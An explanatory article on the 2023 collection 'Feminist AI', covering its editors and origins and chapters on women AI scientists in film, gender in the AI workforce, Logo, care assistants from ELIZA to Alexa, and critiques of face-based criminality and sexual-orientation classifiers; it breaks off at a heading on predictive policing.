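# Feminist AI: Critical Perspectives on Algorithms, Data, and Intelligent Machines (2023)

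## The book, its editors and the Cambridge research behind it

*Feminist AI: Critical Perspectives on Algorithms, Data, and Intelligent Machines* is a collection of 21 chapters on how artificial intelligence and related technologies affect society, and who gains or loses from them. Jude Browne, Stephen Cave, Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney edited it at the University of Cambridge, and Oxford University Press published it in October 2023. The publisher describes feminism as a political project against several connected kinds of injustice, and the contributors write about race, class, disability and old age as well as women. Most contributors are academics, in fields from computer science to literature, though Johnson (2025) points out in a review of the book that some work mainly in activism, the tech industry or the arts.

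Browne, a political theorist, led the research project behind the book and directed Cambridge's Centre for Gender Studies. Her chapter is about structural injustice, Iris Marion Young's term for harm that many people produce together while acting within accepted rules. Cave is a philosopher and former diplomat who directed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre on AI. He had co-edited *AI Narratives* (2020), and his interest in the stories people tell about machines continues in a chapter on film. Drage works on queer, anti-racist and posthumanist theory and has written a book on women's science fiction. McInerney studies histories of gendered and racialised violence and asks whether AI repeats or excuses them. She previously published as Kerry Mackereth, and some chapter credits still use that name, so the chapter on predictive policing is listed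 under both names.

### From a workshop to a book

The book's history starts with a one-day workshop called "AI and Gender", which the Leverhulme Centre held on 20 February 2019. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, helped convene it, and the accounting firm PwC supported it. Seventeen speakers had ten minutes each. The participants then split into four groups, and each group had to make at least three recommendations for new research. Two of the speakers, Lauren Wilcox and Os Keyes, later wrote chapters for the book.

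Collett and Dillon (2019), in *AI and Gender*, worked the groups' ideas up into four research proposals, with Browne and Cave among their reviewers:

- Use gender theory, including trans, queer and postcolonial work, to examine the design and purpose of AI products, and to identify areas where nobody should use AI at all.
- Study existing and planned laws on privacy, design and labour for their effect on gender equality. Ethical codes were plentiful by 2019, but Collett and Dillon saw little work on turning them into legislation.
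- Write guidelines for collecting and handling data, with policing, health and finance as the areas where biased datasets would matter most.
- Find out what keeps women and ethnic minorities out of AI jobs, and look past head counts to the culture of schools and workplaces.

The finished book follows this list unevenly. The first and fourth proposals became groups of chapters, and policing has its own chapter, but none of the 21 chapter titles mentions law or finance.

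Browne and Cave next headed the Gender and Technology Project, which the Centre for Gender Studies ran with the Leverhulme Centre from 2020 to 2022. Christina Gaw funded it, and Drage and McInerney held the two postdoctoral posts named after her. The University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies' *Gender & Technology Research Project* page describes a partnership with industry in which companies would get practical tools for fairer AI and the companies' methods would inform gender studies. It also includes a warning, slightly at odds with this aim, that attempts to use AI against inequality might make the inequality worse.

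The team held two invitation-only workshops on 10 and 19 November 2020. According to the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies, both covered the responsible collection and use of data, the way AI systems sort people into categories, and consumerism and commodification. Most guests at the first workshop came from universities and the research institute AI Now. The second included more people from industry, among them guests from PwC and the self-driving car company Wayve, as well as people from an Egyptian machine-learning community. By February 2021 the team was presenting its study of AI scientists in film to Cambridge seminars, and a version of that study became chapter 5. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence counts the book among the project's key outputs.

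### The tradition the contributors work in

Feminist technology studies is research on how gender relations and technology shape each other. Its writers share a few concepts, and a reader who knows them will be able to follow most of the book.

One idea is situated knowledge. Donna Haraway, a historian of science, argued that people always know things from a particular position. Keyes and Creel (2022), in *Artificial Knowing Otherwise*, give an example from Alison Adam's *Artificial Knowing* (1998), an early feminist study of AI. Adam looked at Cyc, a project begun in 1984 in which engineers typed common sense into a database, fact by fact. According to one entry, an American driver is unlikely to get a speeding ticket for going less than five miles an hour over the limit. The engineers had tagged it as "knowledge" rather than "belief". But if a driver's race, age, gender and type of car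 affect the chance of a ticket, the entry describes some drivers much better than others. It could still be true on average, but Adam objected that the tag hid whose experience it came from. She found a similar problem in Soar, a problem-solving program whose designers had modelled human reasoning on tests of young male students at one American institute.

Today's machine learning systems extract patterns from large collections of existing data, so nobody types facts into them in this way. Keyes and Creel think the old question still applies. Developers have drawn heavily on free sources such as Flickr photographs and Wikipedia articles, so the systems learn from whoever those sites happen to record.

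Judy Wajcman, a sociologist and one of the book's contributors, is the usual reference for mutual shaping, the view that society and technology shape each other and that neither can explain the other alone. In a passage that Collett and Dillon quote, Wajcman wrote that gender relations "can be thought of as materialised in technology", and that masculinity and femininity in turn take some of their meaning from working machines. This is a stronger claim than that prejudiced people build prejudiced tools. It implies that a biased product also changes what its users regard as normal, so correcting the product later will not undo all of its effects.

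Intersectionality, a term from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, means analysing gender together with race, class, disability and other divisions, because their effects combine. According to Collett and Dillon, *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial software that guessed gender from photographs was wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A test that compared women with men without separating them by skin tone would have shown a smaller gap.

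People in the field disagree with many engineers, and to some extent with each other, about how to respond to such a result. The obvious remedy is to add more dark-skinned faces to the training data. This addresses the error rates, which has some value for a person whom a machine keeps misreading, but it leaves open whether anyone should be running the system. Keyes told the 2019 workshop that this kind of software treats gender as one of two types visible in the body, which fails trans people however good the data are. Keyes and Creel add that companies have used worries about bias to justify bringing more diverse populations into facial recognition.

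Four books brought these ideas to a wider readership. In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), Safiya Noble examined racism and sexism in search engines, and in *Race After Technology* (2019), Ruha Benjamin examined how apparently neutral systems reproduce racial hierarchy. Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein offered seven principles for examining and challenging unequal power in data science in *Data Feminism* (2020). They restated these for AI in *Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) and proposed two more, on environmental impact and consent. Sasha Costanza-Chock argued in *Design Justice* (2020) that the people a design affects should lead it and share in its benefits. D'Ignazio, Klein and Costanza-Chock contributed to the Oxford collection. Noble and Benjamin did not, but Harrison's review of *Feminist AI* places it beside their books for its potential reach.

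Keyes and Creel complained that feminist critics are much better at taking systems apart than at building new ones. Adam had at least sketched some new systems, including a legal advice program that would show a user similar past cases and let her decide whether to sue.

### The 21 chapters

Thirteen of the chapters fall fairly easily into three groups:

- Four are about who makes AI and whose work it imitates. Apolline Taillandier returns to Logo, a programming language with a feminist history at MIT in the 1980s. Wajcman and Young (2023), in *Feminism confronts AI*, explain why women are still under-represented in tech jobs. Cave, Dihal and colleagues (2023), in *Shuri in the Sea of Dudes*, study AI engineers in a century of popular film. Jennifer Rhee writes about automated care, from the 1960s chatbot ELIZA to Amazon's Alexa.
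- Five are about systems that judge people. McInerney makes an abolitionist case (police and prisons should be replaced and not reformed) against predictive policing, software that forecasts crime from past records. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov find physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from a face, in modern AI. Keyes covers autism, and Rune Nyrup, Charlene Chu and Elena Falco cover old age. Browne's chapter on structural injustice also belongs here.
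- Four look for other ways to build and think about machines. N. Katherine Hayles proposes "technosymbiosis", an image of humans and AI enmeshed in a shared environment. Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota knowledge. Neema Iyer, Garnett Achieng and Chenai Chair imagine African women in control of their own data. Costanza-Chock sets out design justice.

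The other eight are harder to sort. Three of them concern war, money and labour.

Wilcox's chapter, "No Humans in the Loop", is about killer robots. Its title alludes to a common demand from campaigners against autonomous weapons, that a human "in the loop" approve each use of force. Johnson singles the chapter out for examining what "human" means. In the 2019 workshop talk, Wilcox had argued that gender helps produce racial distinctions, and that AI, the gender binary and colonialism are all attempts to fix and rank identities. If that is right, a human supervisor is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the supervisor may not see everyone on the ground as equally human.

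Lelia Marie Hampton writes about racial capitalism, Cedric Robinson's idea that capital accumulation relies on value taken from racialised groups. Hampton (2021) applied this idea to machine learning in *Techno Racial Capitalism*, a one-page forerunner of the chapter. Hampton argues that companies gather data from billions of people, often without informed consent, pay the workers who label it very little, and sell weapons and surveillance tools to states that use them against racialised people. The page is a definition with footnotes and no figures, so it is better read as a statement of the theory than as evidence that the industry could not run any other way.

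Sareeta Amrute also writes about digital workers. In the original version of the chapter, Amrute considered the range of people who do digital labour, beyond the stock figures of the "brogrammer" and the call-centre worker. Amrute argued that analyses of algorithms should include these workers, and that they should also count among the designers.

The remaining five lean towards art and theory. Neda Atanasoski discusses sex robots through performance art and, as Harrison quotes the chapter, holds that "all AI is to a certain extent a performance". D'Ignazio and Klein argue against the assumption that a good chart must be free of feeling. Their book *Data Feminism* gives the counterexample of an animation of American gun deaths, which draws each life as an arc and continues it in grey through the years the victim lost. Michele Elam considers artists of colour who use AI and who treat race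 as a changing social process, whereas commercial systems treat it as a data point. Caroline Bassett applies the theorist Lauren Berlant's term "cruel optimism" to hopes about technology. Berlant used it for an attachment to something that stands in the way of one's own flourishing.

Drage and Federica Frabetti work with performativity, a concept they take from Judith Butler and Karen Barad. Butler claims that gender comes into being through repeated acts and has no fixed core behind them. Collett and Dillon had already drawn a parallel with AI because computers also repeat processes, but the parallel is rather loose, since all computing involves repetition. Drage and Frabetti propose a more specific mechanism, in which a system that labels an event helps to make it into that kind of event. In related research they studied Dataminr, a platform that scans for breaking events in real time.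 The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence reports their finding that, when police use it, the platform is more likely to flag a group of Black and Brown people as a potentially dangerous protest. The centre gives no figure for the difference. The theoretical point would hold at any error rate, because officers who arrive expecting a dangerous protest may well behave in ways that produce one.

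### What was new in 2023

Oxford describes the contents as "original and essential works", but a good part of the book had appeared before. Chapter 11, Amrute's *Of Techno-Ethics and Techno-Affects*, was published under the same title in *Feminist Review* in 2019. Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov posted "Physiognomy's New Clothes" online in 2017. The essay by Lewis and colleagues dates from 2018, Keyes's from 2020 and Elam's from 2022, and Costanza-Chock's chapter shares its title with one in *Design Justice*. Four more chapters are closely related to earlier publications: Hampton's one-page entry, *Data Feminism*, a journal article on the film study, and a report by Iyer, Chair and Achieng. The other eleven appear to be new. The mix makes the book useful as a reader in the field, but it also dates it. The research project had ended before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and no chapter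 title mentions large language models.

The publisher also calls the book "the first volume to bring together leading feminist thinkers from across the disciplines" on the impact of AI and related technologies. The Leverhulme Centre calls it the "first multidisciplinary volume on feminist approaches to AI". Feminist work on AI predates the book, however. *Shaping feminist artificial intelligence* (Toupin, 2023) begins the history of this work with Adam and her graduate students in the 1990s.

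The claim is more plausible for edited collections, though there are several rivals. Janina Loh and Mark Coeckelbergh's *Feminist Philosophy of Technology* (2019), which Rose (2021) reviewed in *Postdigital Science and Education*, is a weak rival because it concerns technology at large. The German publication *Wenn KI, dann feministisch* ("If AI, then feminist") is a stronger one. Antonakis and von Schwichow (2025) report in *Can AI be feminist?* that netzforma*, an association for feminist internet policy, published it in 2020 with contributions from scholars and activists.

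Klipphahn-Karge, Koster and Morais dos Santos Bruss edited *Queere KI* (2023) from a symposium in Dresden in June 2021, where Drage had given a paper. Its chapters on physiognomy, disability and performance overlap with the subjects of *Feminist AI*. The same three editors' English collection, *Queer Reflections on AI*, has a publication date of 17 July 2023, less than three months before *Feminist AI*. *Feminist AI* could still be called the first if queer theory is treated as a separate field, but that is an odd defence for a book whose editors include a queer theorist. It is probably the first large English-language collection on AI with feminism in its title that draws on this many disciplines.

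## Gender in AI work: film scientists, the workforce, Logo and voice assistants

Chapter 5 of *Feminist AI* is based on a study of a century of popular films, in which Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal, Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney found that nine out of 116 characters who build intelligent machines were women. They published the same study in the journal *Public Understanding of Science* as *Who makes AI?* (2023). An illustrated report, Cave, Dihal and colleagues' *Who Makes AI?*, breaks down the figure.

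### A century of AI scientists on film

The team started with 1,413 high-earning or prize-winning films from 1920 to 2020. According to Barker's *How do you picture AI scientists?*, they drew on lists from *The Guardian*, *Science*, *Wired UK* and other outlets, and used revenue as a stand-in for audience size. They defined AI as "autonomous technology", which included *Metropolis* (1927) and *The Terminator* but excluded Frankenstein's monster. That left 142 films, of which 86 showed or clearly referred to at least one AI scientist or engineer. The team assigned each of these characters a gender based on the pronouns used in the film.

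The 116 "AI professionals" include non-human characters and companies. The male total of 107 consists of 88 men, ten male robots, aliens, animals or AIs, and nine companies with male bosses, which are counted because some films never identify an individual scientist in charge. The female total of nine consists of seven women, an alien in *Transformers: The Last Knight*, and Smiler, an emoji who runs a company in *The Emoji Movie*. This is an odd way to count, but it hardly affects the result. Of the 95 humans, seven are women, or 7%.

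The earliest of the nine is Frau Farbissina in the 1997 comedy *Austin Powers*, so the first 77 years of the period have none. Shuri, the inventor named in the chapter's title, appears in *Avengers: Infinity War* (2018).

Women are underrepresented in films generally, but less severely than among film AI scientists. Smith, Pieper and Wheeler (2024), in *Inequality in 1,700 Popular Films*, found that women and girls had 31.7% of the speaking parts in popular films of 2023, barely more than the 29.9% of 2007. The figure for computing jobs on screen is a closer comparison. Cave and colleagues cite a 2018 study by the Geena Davis Institute, which researches gender in the media, that found women were 8.6% of characters in computer science. If that is right, filmmakers may treat AI scientists much as they treat other computer scientists.

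The team also classed 38 of the 116 as geniuses, and 37 of those were male. Their main example is Tony Stark of the *Iron Man* films, who designs a circuit board at four, graduates from MIT at 17 and later solves time travel in one night. The link between AI and genius is clear enough from these numbers. It is harder to tell whether filmmakers deny genius to women AI scientists in particular, because there are only nine. If the label had nothing to do with gender, about three of the nine would be expected to have it, but one or none would still have it by chance about one time in seven.

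The findings on subordinate women have the same weakness, and the published figures disagree. The report's summary describes four of the eight women scientists as inferior or subservient to a man, but its later pages list five. Three work for men (in *I, Robot*, *The Machine* and *Austin Powers*), and the other two are the daughter (*Inspector Gadget*) and the wife (*Transcendence*) of a male genius. Cave, Dihal and colleagues (2023, *Who Makes AI?*) give five out of nine in a blog post. They also count four of the nine as sacrificing themselves or dying for the plot, while the report counts three.

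*Transcendence* (2014) best supports the team's reading. A fan asks for "Dr Caster's" autograph and means the husband, although his wife Evelyn, also Dr Caster, is standing beside him. Yet the plot depends on her being expert enough to take apart his AI system and upload his mind to it. The report lacks a comparison with men, though. It gives no count of how many of the 107 male figures work for another man, or how many die, as Nathan, the reclusive genius of *Ex Machina*, does.

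In 19 of the 86 films, a male creator builds a human-like AI to satisfy his own desire, such as replacing a dead relative or making an ideal lover. The team connects this with "womb envy", men's supposed envy of the ability to give birth. We cannot tell from this count whether envy explains the pattern.

The team found women among the directors of two of the 142 films, *Captain Marvel* and *Jupiter Ascending*, and both films also had a co-director who presented as a man. This is the basis for the widely repeated result that no influential AI film had a woman as its sole director. The result depends on the team's rule of recording each director's gender as the director presented it when the film came out. Lana and Lilly Wachowski, who are both trans women, presented as men when they made the first three *Matrix* films, and only Lana presented as a woman by the time of *Jupiter Ascending*.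 Under a rule that counted them as women throughout, four of the films would have had only women as directors.

Barker explains that the rule reflects how the industry received and funded the work at the time, which seems fair for a study of who gets to make films. But the paper's abstract states the result without this condition, and readers could easily take it as a statement about who the Wachowskis are. Even under the more generous rule, only five of the 142 films have at least one woman director.

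### From the screen to careers and products

Cave and colleagues draw two further conclusions. They think the lack of women on screen discourages women from working in AI, and that a mostly male workforce may build products that fail women or discriminate against them. They tested neither in the film study. For the first they rely on several other pieces of research:

- Bian and colleagues (2018) found that women lose interest in fields that stress brilliance over other qualities. This is probably the most useful of the studies, because it is about how a message affects women's choices. But the messages concerned jobs and courses, and were not films.
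- Steinke (2017), in *Adolescent Girls' STEM Identity Formation and Media Images of STEM Professionals*, argues that popular media have created and kept alive a stereotype of women as less talented and less successful in science and engineering. Steinke also notes that more women scientists have appeared in recent television dramas such as *CSI*.
- PwC (2017) linked a lack of female role models to girls' choice of subjects. In a 2019 survey of 1,000 women by Women in Tech, 18% named "perceptions" as the main thing that puts women off the technology sector, which leaves 82% who did not.

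*Cinema has helped 'entrench' gender inequality in AI*, a University of Cambridge press statement from February 2023, discusses whether fictional characters change anyone's career. The team points to the "Scully effect" as evidence that they do. In a 2018 survey, 63% of women in science and technology jobs said that Dana Scully, the scientist in *The X-Files*, had been a role model.

The 63% is weak evidence for the team's argument. It covers only women already in these jobs, so it cannot show how many others a lack of characters like Scully kept out. The survey also included women outside science and compared regular viewers of the series with other women. This comparison is more relevant, but women who already liked science may have watched more of the series. A person can also admire a character without choosing a career because of her, but the team's blog post equates the two, calling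 Scully "a reason they went into science". One of the survey's publishers was 21st Century Fox, the company behind *The X-Files*.

Films may reflect the workforce as well as shape it, since the paper's abstract lists real-life inequality among the possible explanations for what is on screen. Anyone who accepts mutual shaping would expect both effects. Counting characters cannot separate them or measure the size of either. A better test would follow girls over several years and record what they watch.

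To link the workforce to its products, the team cites *Invisible Women* (2019), Caroline Criado Perez's book on missing data about women. They claim only that male dominance "may contribute" to bad products. That caution is justified, because a mixed team that trained its system on the same data could easily make the same mistakes. Who checks the system probably does matter, though, as two Black women published the error rates in *Gender Shades*.

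### How many women work in AI

To show that AI is even more male in films than in real life, Cave and colleagues compare their 8% for films with 22% for women among AI professionals. The 22% goes back at least to *Will AI make the gender gap in the workplace harder to close?* (2018) by Duke, a LinkedIn executive who took it from the site's data. This means they are comparing a hundred years of films with a single recent year of LinkedIn data.

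It is also out of date. Duke saw no sign in 2018 that the gap was closing, but the World Economic Forum's *Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age* (2025), written with LinkedIn, reported that it had narrowed in 74 of 75 economies since then. Carrier Management (2026) summarises LinkedIn's August 2026 analysis of roughly 15,000 companies in 27 countries. According to The Persistent, LinkedIn defines "AI companies" as those where at least a tenth of jobs are explicitly about AI. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) gives the American hiring figures. *Mind the gender gap* (Young, Wajcman and Sprejer, 2023) quotes a higher share from 2021 that includes data jobs.

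| Group | Share of women | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI professionals worldwide, 2018 | 22% | Duke |
| AI and data workers worldwide, 2021 | 32% | Young and colleagues |
| AI roles at AI companies, 2026 | 27% | Carrier Management |
| AI roles at other companies, 2026 | 31% | Carrier Management |
| Executives at AI companies, 2026 | 13% | Carrier Management |
| US hires into AI roles, 2025 | 26% | Axios |
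| US hires as "member of technical staff", 2025 | 18% | Axios |
| US data annotators | about 50% | Axios |

For AI jobs as a whole, a figure between 27% and 31% is a better guide in 2026 than 22%. The sources in the table cover different countries and define AI work differently, and LinkedIn depends on what its members put in their profiles, so the table is not evidence of a steady rise. In 2025, women were half of American hires into other jobs but only 26% of hires into AI roles, so recent recruitment will not bring women's numbers level with men's.

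Some reports of the 2026 analysis understate the gaps. Burleigh (2026), in *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills*, writes that women's share of AI roles is "10% lower" than their share of other jobs. The gap is ten percentage points, as CIO Dive reports. A ten-point drop from 40% would leave 30%, while a 10% drop would leave 36%.

### Why hiring more women may not be enough

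In the abstract of chapter 4, Wajcman and Young argue that employing more women and people from marginalised groups will not be enough, and that tech companies need "an upheaval" in their culture and politics. For example, a company could reach equal numbers by hiring women as data annotators while men went on designing the models. In the last two rows of the table, the median advertised pay is $223,000 for a "member of technical staff" at an AI lab, who does research and advanced engineering, and $51,000 for a data annotator, who labels the examples that systems learn from.

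Wajcman had found this kind of sorting before the current boom. Her study with Young and Sprejer also found gaps between men and women in seniority, industry, self-confidence and the rate of leaving. Young and colleagues trace the pattern to an old association between technical skill and masculinity. If women leave faster than men, some of the women hired in a recruitment drive will only replace those who left.

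The job figures fit this argument, but they do not prove that company culture is the cause. Differences in training or in what people want from a job could produce some of the same pattern. It is also much harder to tell whether a firm's politics have changed than whether it has met a hiring target. I expect hiring and political change to depend on each other, since a few women in junior posts are badly placed to start an upheaval.

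The chapter also covers how automation will affect women's jobs. In the World Economic Forum paper's US estimate, based on LinkedIn members, women hold 57% of the jobs in which generative AI can copy much of the work and adds little to the rest, but 46% of the jobs it is likely to make more productive. These are forecasts based on lists of skills, and employers may behave differently.

Wajcman and Young also criticise how computer scientists try to remove bias. According to Johnson's review of *Feminist AI*, they doubt that an "objective" measure of fairness, or even objective data, could exist, and they connect the idea of such objectivity with the "view from nowhere" that feminist writers have long criticised.

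Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a firm whose records rate 60 of the men and 30 of the women as qualified. If software picks everyone rated qualified, it will choose twice as many men as women. If it picks 45 of each, it will reject 15 men rated qualified and accept 15 women rated unqualified. Each rule meets a standard of fairness that people seriously defend, and no calculation can determine which to use. If the ratings came from managers who preferred men, the first rule would also repeat that preference.

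Somebody has to make a judgement, and Wajcman and Young are right that a formula can hide it. But this is no reason to stop measuring, since *Gender Shades* based its case against commercial face analysis on a table of error rates.

### Logo and a different style of programming

In chapter 3, Apolline Taillandier writes about people who wanted to change computing itself as well as who does it. Johnson describes the chapter's subject as "an early attempt to create feminist coding". The attempt centred on Logo, a programming language for children.

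Logo began at the research firm BBN, and the mathematician Seymour Papert soon set up a group for it inside MIT's AI laboratory. Kahn points out that Logo was close to AI research. Its design came from Lisp, the first prominent AI language, and children used it early on for robotics, game-playing programs and computer poetry. In the best-known exercise, a child steers a "turtle", either a small robot or a shape on a screen. The commands FORWARD 50 and RIGHT 90, repeated four times, draw a square. A child who gets stuck can walk the route to work out what the turtle should do next.

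In the 1980s Papert worked with Sherry Turkle, who studied people's relationships with computers. They objected to the idea that good programmers all think alike. The standard advice was to plan from the top down by dividing a problem into parts, writing each part as a sealed unit and then forgetting how it works inside. Turkle and Papert noticed that some capable children instead wrote programs by trying out and rearranging the pieces. They called these children *bricoleurs*, a French word for people who make things from whatever is at hand.

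Papert and Turkle's *Styles and Voices* describes Alex, a nine-year-old at a Boston school where pupils used Logo and motorised Lego for at least an hour a day. Most children attached wheels to a motor to make them roll, but Alex turned the wheels on their sides to make flat shoes for a robot and let the motor's vibration shuffle it along.

Turkle and Papert's *Epistemological Pluralism and the Revaluation of the Concrete* argues that this hands-on approach deserves equal standing with planning. "Epistemological pluralism" means that there is more than one good way of knowing something. The argument is feminist because Turkle and Papert found the hands-on style more often among girls and women. A course that accepts only planners will drive out able students for reasons unrelated to what computers require. The remedy is then to change the course, whereas many schemes for getting girls into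 computing try to change the girls. Harrison, reviewing *Feminist AI*, says that Taillandier's account of Logo shows potential for a feminist theory of knowledge in AI.

There are good reasons for caution about this history:

- The claim about girls can turn into a stereotype of its own. The writer of *Coming Back to Turkle and Papert*, who admires the work, is uneasy about its framework of gender difference and calls it typical of the 1980s. It helps that Alex is a boy.
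- Logo did not start out as a feminist project. According to *Contentious Others*, an abstract on its history in three countries, it belonged to a libertarian and anti-authoritarian movement in education, and its supporters only later presented it as a tool against patriarchy. Researchers in Edinburgh thought that the social structures which create gender differences would limit what it could do.
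- Ames (2018), in *Hackers, Computers, and Cooperation*, connects Logo with early hacker culture and finds in that culture a narrow view of how people work and learn.

Later events also count against the hope. Turkle and Papert were interested in "emergent" AI, in which intelligence comes from many simple elements interacting, without anyone supplying the rules. Neural networks, which work roughly like this, now dominate the field, but men still got 82% of those "member of technical staff" jobs in 2025. A less rule-bound technique has not been enough to open up the profession. Their classroom idea may still be right, because most AI engineers never learned to program the way they recommended.

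### From ELIZA to Alexa

Chapter 10, by Jennifer Rhee, is about the work that AI imitates. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT between 1964 and 1966. The program imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what the user typed into a question. For example, "I am unhappy" might produce a question about how long the user had been unhappy. Zeavin writes in *Care as a Tool, Care as a Weapon* that "AI for care is as old as AI itself".

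Rhee had made a similar historical argument in an earlier book. A review in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) quotes its claim that AI and care work, "a feminized and routinely undervalued form of labor", have been entangled from the start. Besides ELIZA, the book discusses two fictional machines, Helen in Richard Powers's novel *Galatea 2.2* and Samantha, the voice in the film *Her*. Rhee argues that such machines devalue care and hide the people who provide it.

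The chapter extends this to Amazon's Alexa and other digital assistants. On this view, a company takes tasks that women have mostly done for little or no pay, such as reminding, soothing and keeping track of a household, and sells them as a service that is always available and never needs anything back. Giving Alexa a male voice would not resolve the objection, because the objection is about the work and how little people value it.

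*Caring is Connecting* (2023) examines Alexa Together, a service for monitoring elderly or disabled relatives, and suggests that marketing it as caregiving may ease people's worries about privacy while the device collects data on the person at home.

ELIZA is the less convincing of the two examples in the chapter's title. Its name supports Rhee's argument, since Weizenbaum took it from Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller whom a professor teaches to speak like a lady in *Pygmalion*. But the program imitated the methods of Carl Rogers, and psychotherapy in the 1960s was a respected profession that included many men. An assistant that keeps the shopping list is much closer to the unpaid work that people expect women to do.

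Chatbots of the mid-2020s look like an obvious test of Rhee's argument, but support for it is still thin. The Fuller Project, a news organisation that reports on women, makes almost the same case, saying that millions of people now turn to chatbots for comfort, company or love while the women who do this work in person, as teachers, nurses and carers, remain underpaid. That is journalism rather than research, and the low pay is much older than the chatbots. The popularity of AI companions fits Rhee's claim that companies can sell automated care. Showing that this makes people value human care less would require different evidence, such as a fall in carers' pay where companions have spread, or a change in what regular users think a carer's time is worth.

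## Systems that judge people: faces, policing, autism and age

The chapters of *Feminist AI* on faces, policing, autism and old age all give reasons to doubt that better training data, the remedy engineers usually look for, is enough to stop software from misjudging people. The reasons differ, and better data would help more in some of these cases than in others.

### Reading character from faces

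Chapter 13 is by two AI researchers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Margaret Mitchell, and Alexander Todorov, a psychologist who studies first impressions. They discuss two face classifiers, one for criminals and one for gay people, as a return of physiognomy. Johnson lists the chapter as *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, the title of their 2017 essay. But the chapter's opening, which Todorov's business school posts as *Physiognomy in the Age of AI* (2023), also covers the sexual orientation classifier, the subject of a separate 2017 article, so the chapter is probably a reworking of both pieces. Agüera y Arcas reuses this material in a later book, *Who Are We Now?*, which gives the argument in detail.

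*Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images* (2016) describes the criminality classifier. Wu and Zhang collected 1,856 photographs of Chinese men. They took 1,126 pictures of "non-criminals" from the web and 730 of "criminals" from police sources, including 330 of wanted suspects. They cropped each picture to the face and upper neck, converted it to greyscale and trained four kinds of classifier to tell the groups apart. The best, a neural network, was right 89.51% of the time. A program that always answered "non-criminal" would have been right 61% of the time.

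The two groups differed most around the eyes and mouth. The "criminals" had, on average, a more curved upper lip and a narrower angle between the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, a case study from a university course, suggests that smiling explains the differences around the mouth, because a smile straightens the upper lip and spreads the corners of the mouth. People tend to pick flattering pictures for a company website, but the police have no reason to do so.

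A classifier can score well this way without detecting anything about crime. Training adjusts the classifier until its answers match the labels on the pictures. It can use any consistent difference between the two sets of pictures to do this, whether in the bones of the face, the expression, the clothes or the camera.

In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang replied to several of these suspicions. They said they had controlled for smiles but not for fainter differences, such as a relaxed or strained look, and that their Chinese colleagues saw the "non-criminals" as more relaxed. This does little to defend the result, since a relaxed mouth is still an expression. Their answer on clothing is better. Agüera y Arcas noticed white collars on the sample "non-criminals" and none on the "criminals", but the classifiers were given only the cropped faces,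 so shirts probably explain little. Wu and Zhang also apologised for being unable to control for social class, a related problem, and they expect that the score would drop if they could.

They also pointed out that when they labelled the faces at random, their classifiers failed, with an accuracy of about 48%. That is good evidence that the classifiers had not just memorised a small set of pictures. But random labels also break the link between a picture's label and its source, so the test cannot rule out that the classifiers used the source to tell the pictures apart.

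In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (2020), Bowyer, King and colleagues found the same flaw in a study that reported 97% accuracy. All its "criminal" pictures were printed mugshots digitised with one model of camera, while the rest were photographs of live people from five other collections. The file formats also matched the labels exactly. The references in *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), a paper on AI models that handle both images and text, list a criminal-tendency study of this kind as retracted.

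Even if a researcher photographed everyone with the same camera, in the same room and with the same expression, each picture would still need a correct label of criminal or not criminal. Bowyer and colleagues imagine five pictures of one person: before any thought of crime, while planning one, after committing it, in prison and after release. Nobody can say which of these show a criminal face, because the face does not change at any of those points. The legal definition of crime also changes over time. Marital rape, for example, became a crime in the various American states only between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s.

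Bowyer and colleagues conclude that such a classifier is impossible. Even in perfect photographs, a weak correlation between faces and convictions might remain, perhaps because judges and juries treat people with "untrustworthy" faces more harshly. Agüera y Arcas cites a study of people convicted of first-degree murder, in which those with such faces were more likely to be sentenced to death, even among people who were later exonerated. A classifier trained on convictions would then learn the courts' bias. Wu and Zhang now call their use of convictions as ground truth "a serious oversight".

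Wu and Zhang also oppose any practical use of the classifier, and their own figures show why. They put the crime rate in China at 0.36%, and their classifier flags 89% of "criminals" and 7% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 men, it would flag about 320 of the 360 criminals and 6,975 of the 99,640 others, so only 4.39% of the men it flagged would be criminals. Wu and Zhang offered this figure to reassure people alarmed by the 89%, but it also means that a police force that bought the software because of the 89% would mostly stop innocent men.

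Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained the other classifier on 35,326 pictures from an American dating site. Shown one gay and one straight person, it correctly identified which was gay for 81% of pairs of men and 71% of pairs of women. Wang and Kosinski attributed much of this accuracy to face shape, and suggested that hormones before birth were the cause. Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov surveyed Americans about their appearance. For pairs of women, a rule that used only eyeshadow was right 63% of the time, and adding six more yes/no questions, on topics like hair length and liking how one looks in glasses, raised this to 70%. Camera angle could account for some of the apparent differences in jaw and nose, since straight men more often take selfies from below and straight women from above.

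The survey shows that grooming could explain almost all of the 71%, but doesn't establish that it does, and Agüera y Arcas gives no matching figure for men. Research on human guesses also points to grooming. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* reports that people guessed strangers' wealth from dating photographs with about 57% accuracy, but only 51.5% when the photographs were standardised.

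Predicting what strangers will think of a face is a more reasonable task, because the viewers' ratings can serve as the labels. *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026) describes such a system for robots and other interfaces. Its developers warn that the predictions show how a person comes across, not what the person is like, and that nobody should base important decisions on them. Wu and Zhang say they too were interested in first impressions, but if so, they should have trained their system on viewers' ratings instead of convictions.

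### Predictive policing and unreported violence

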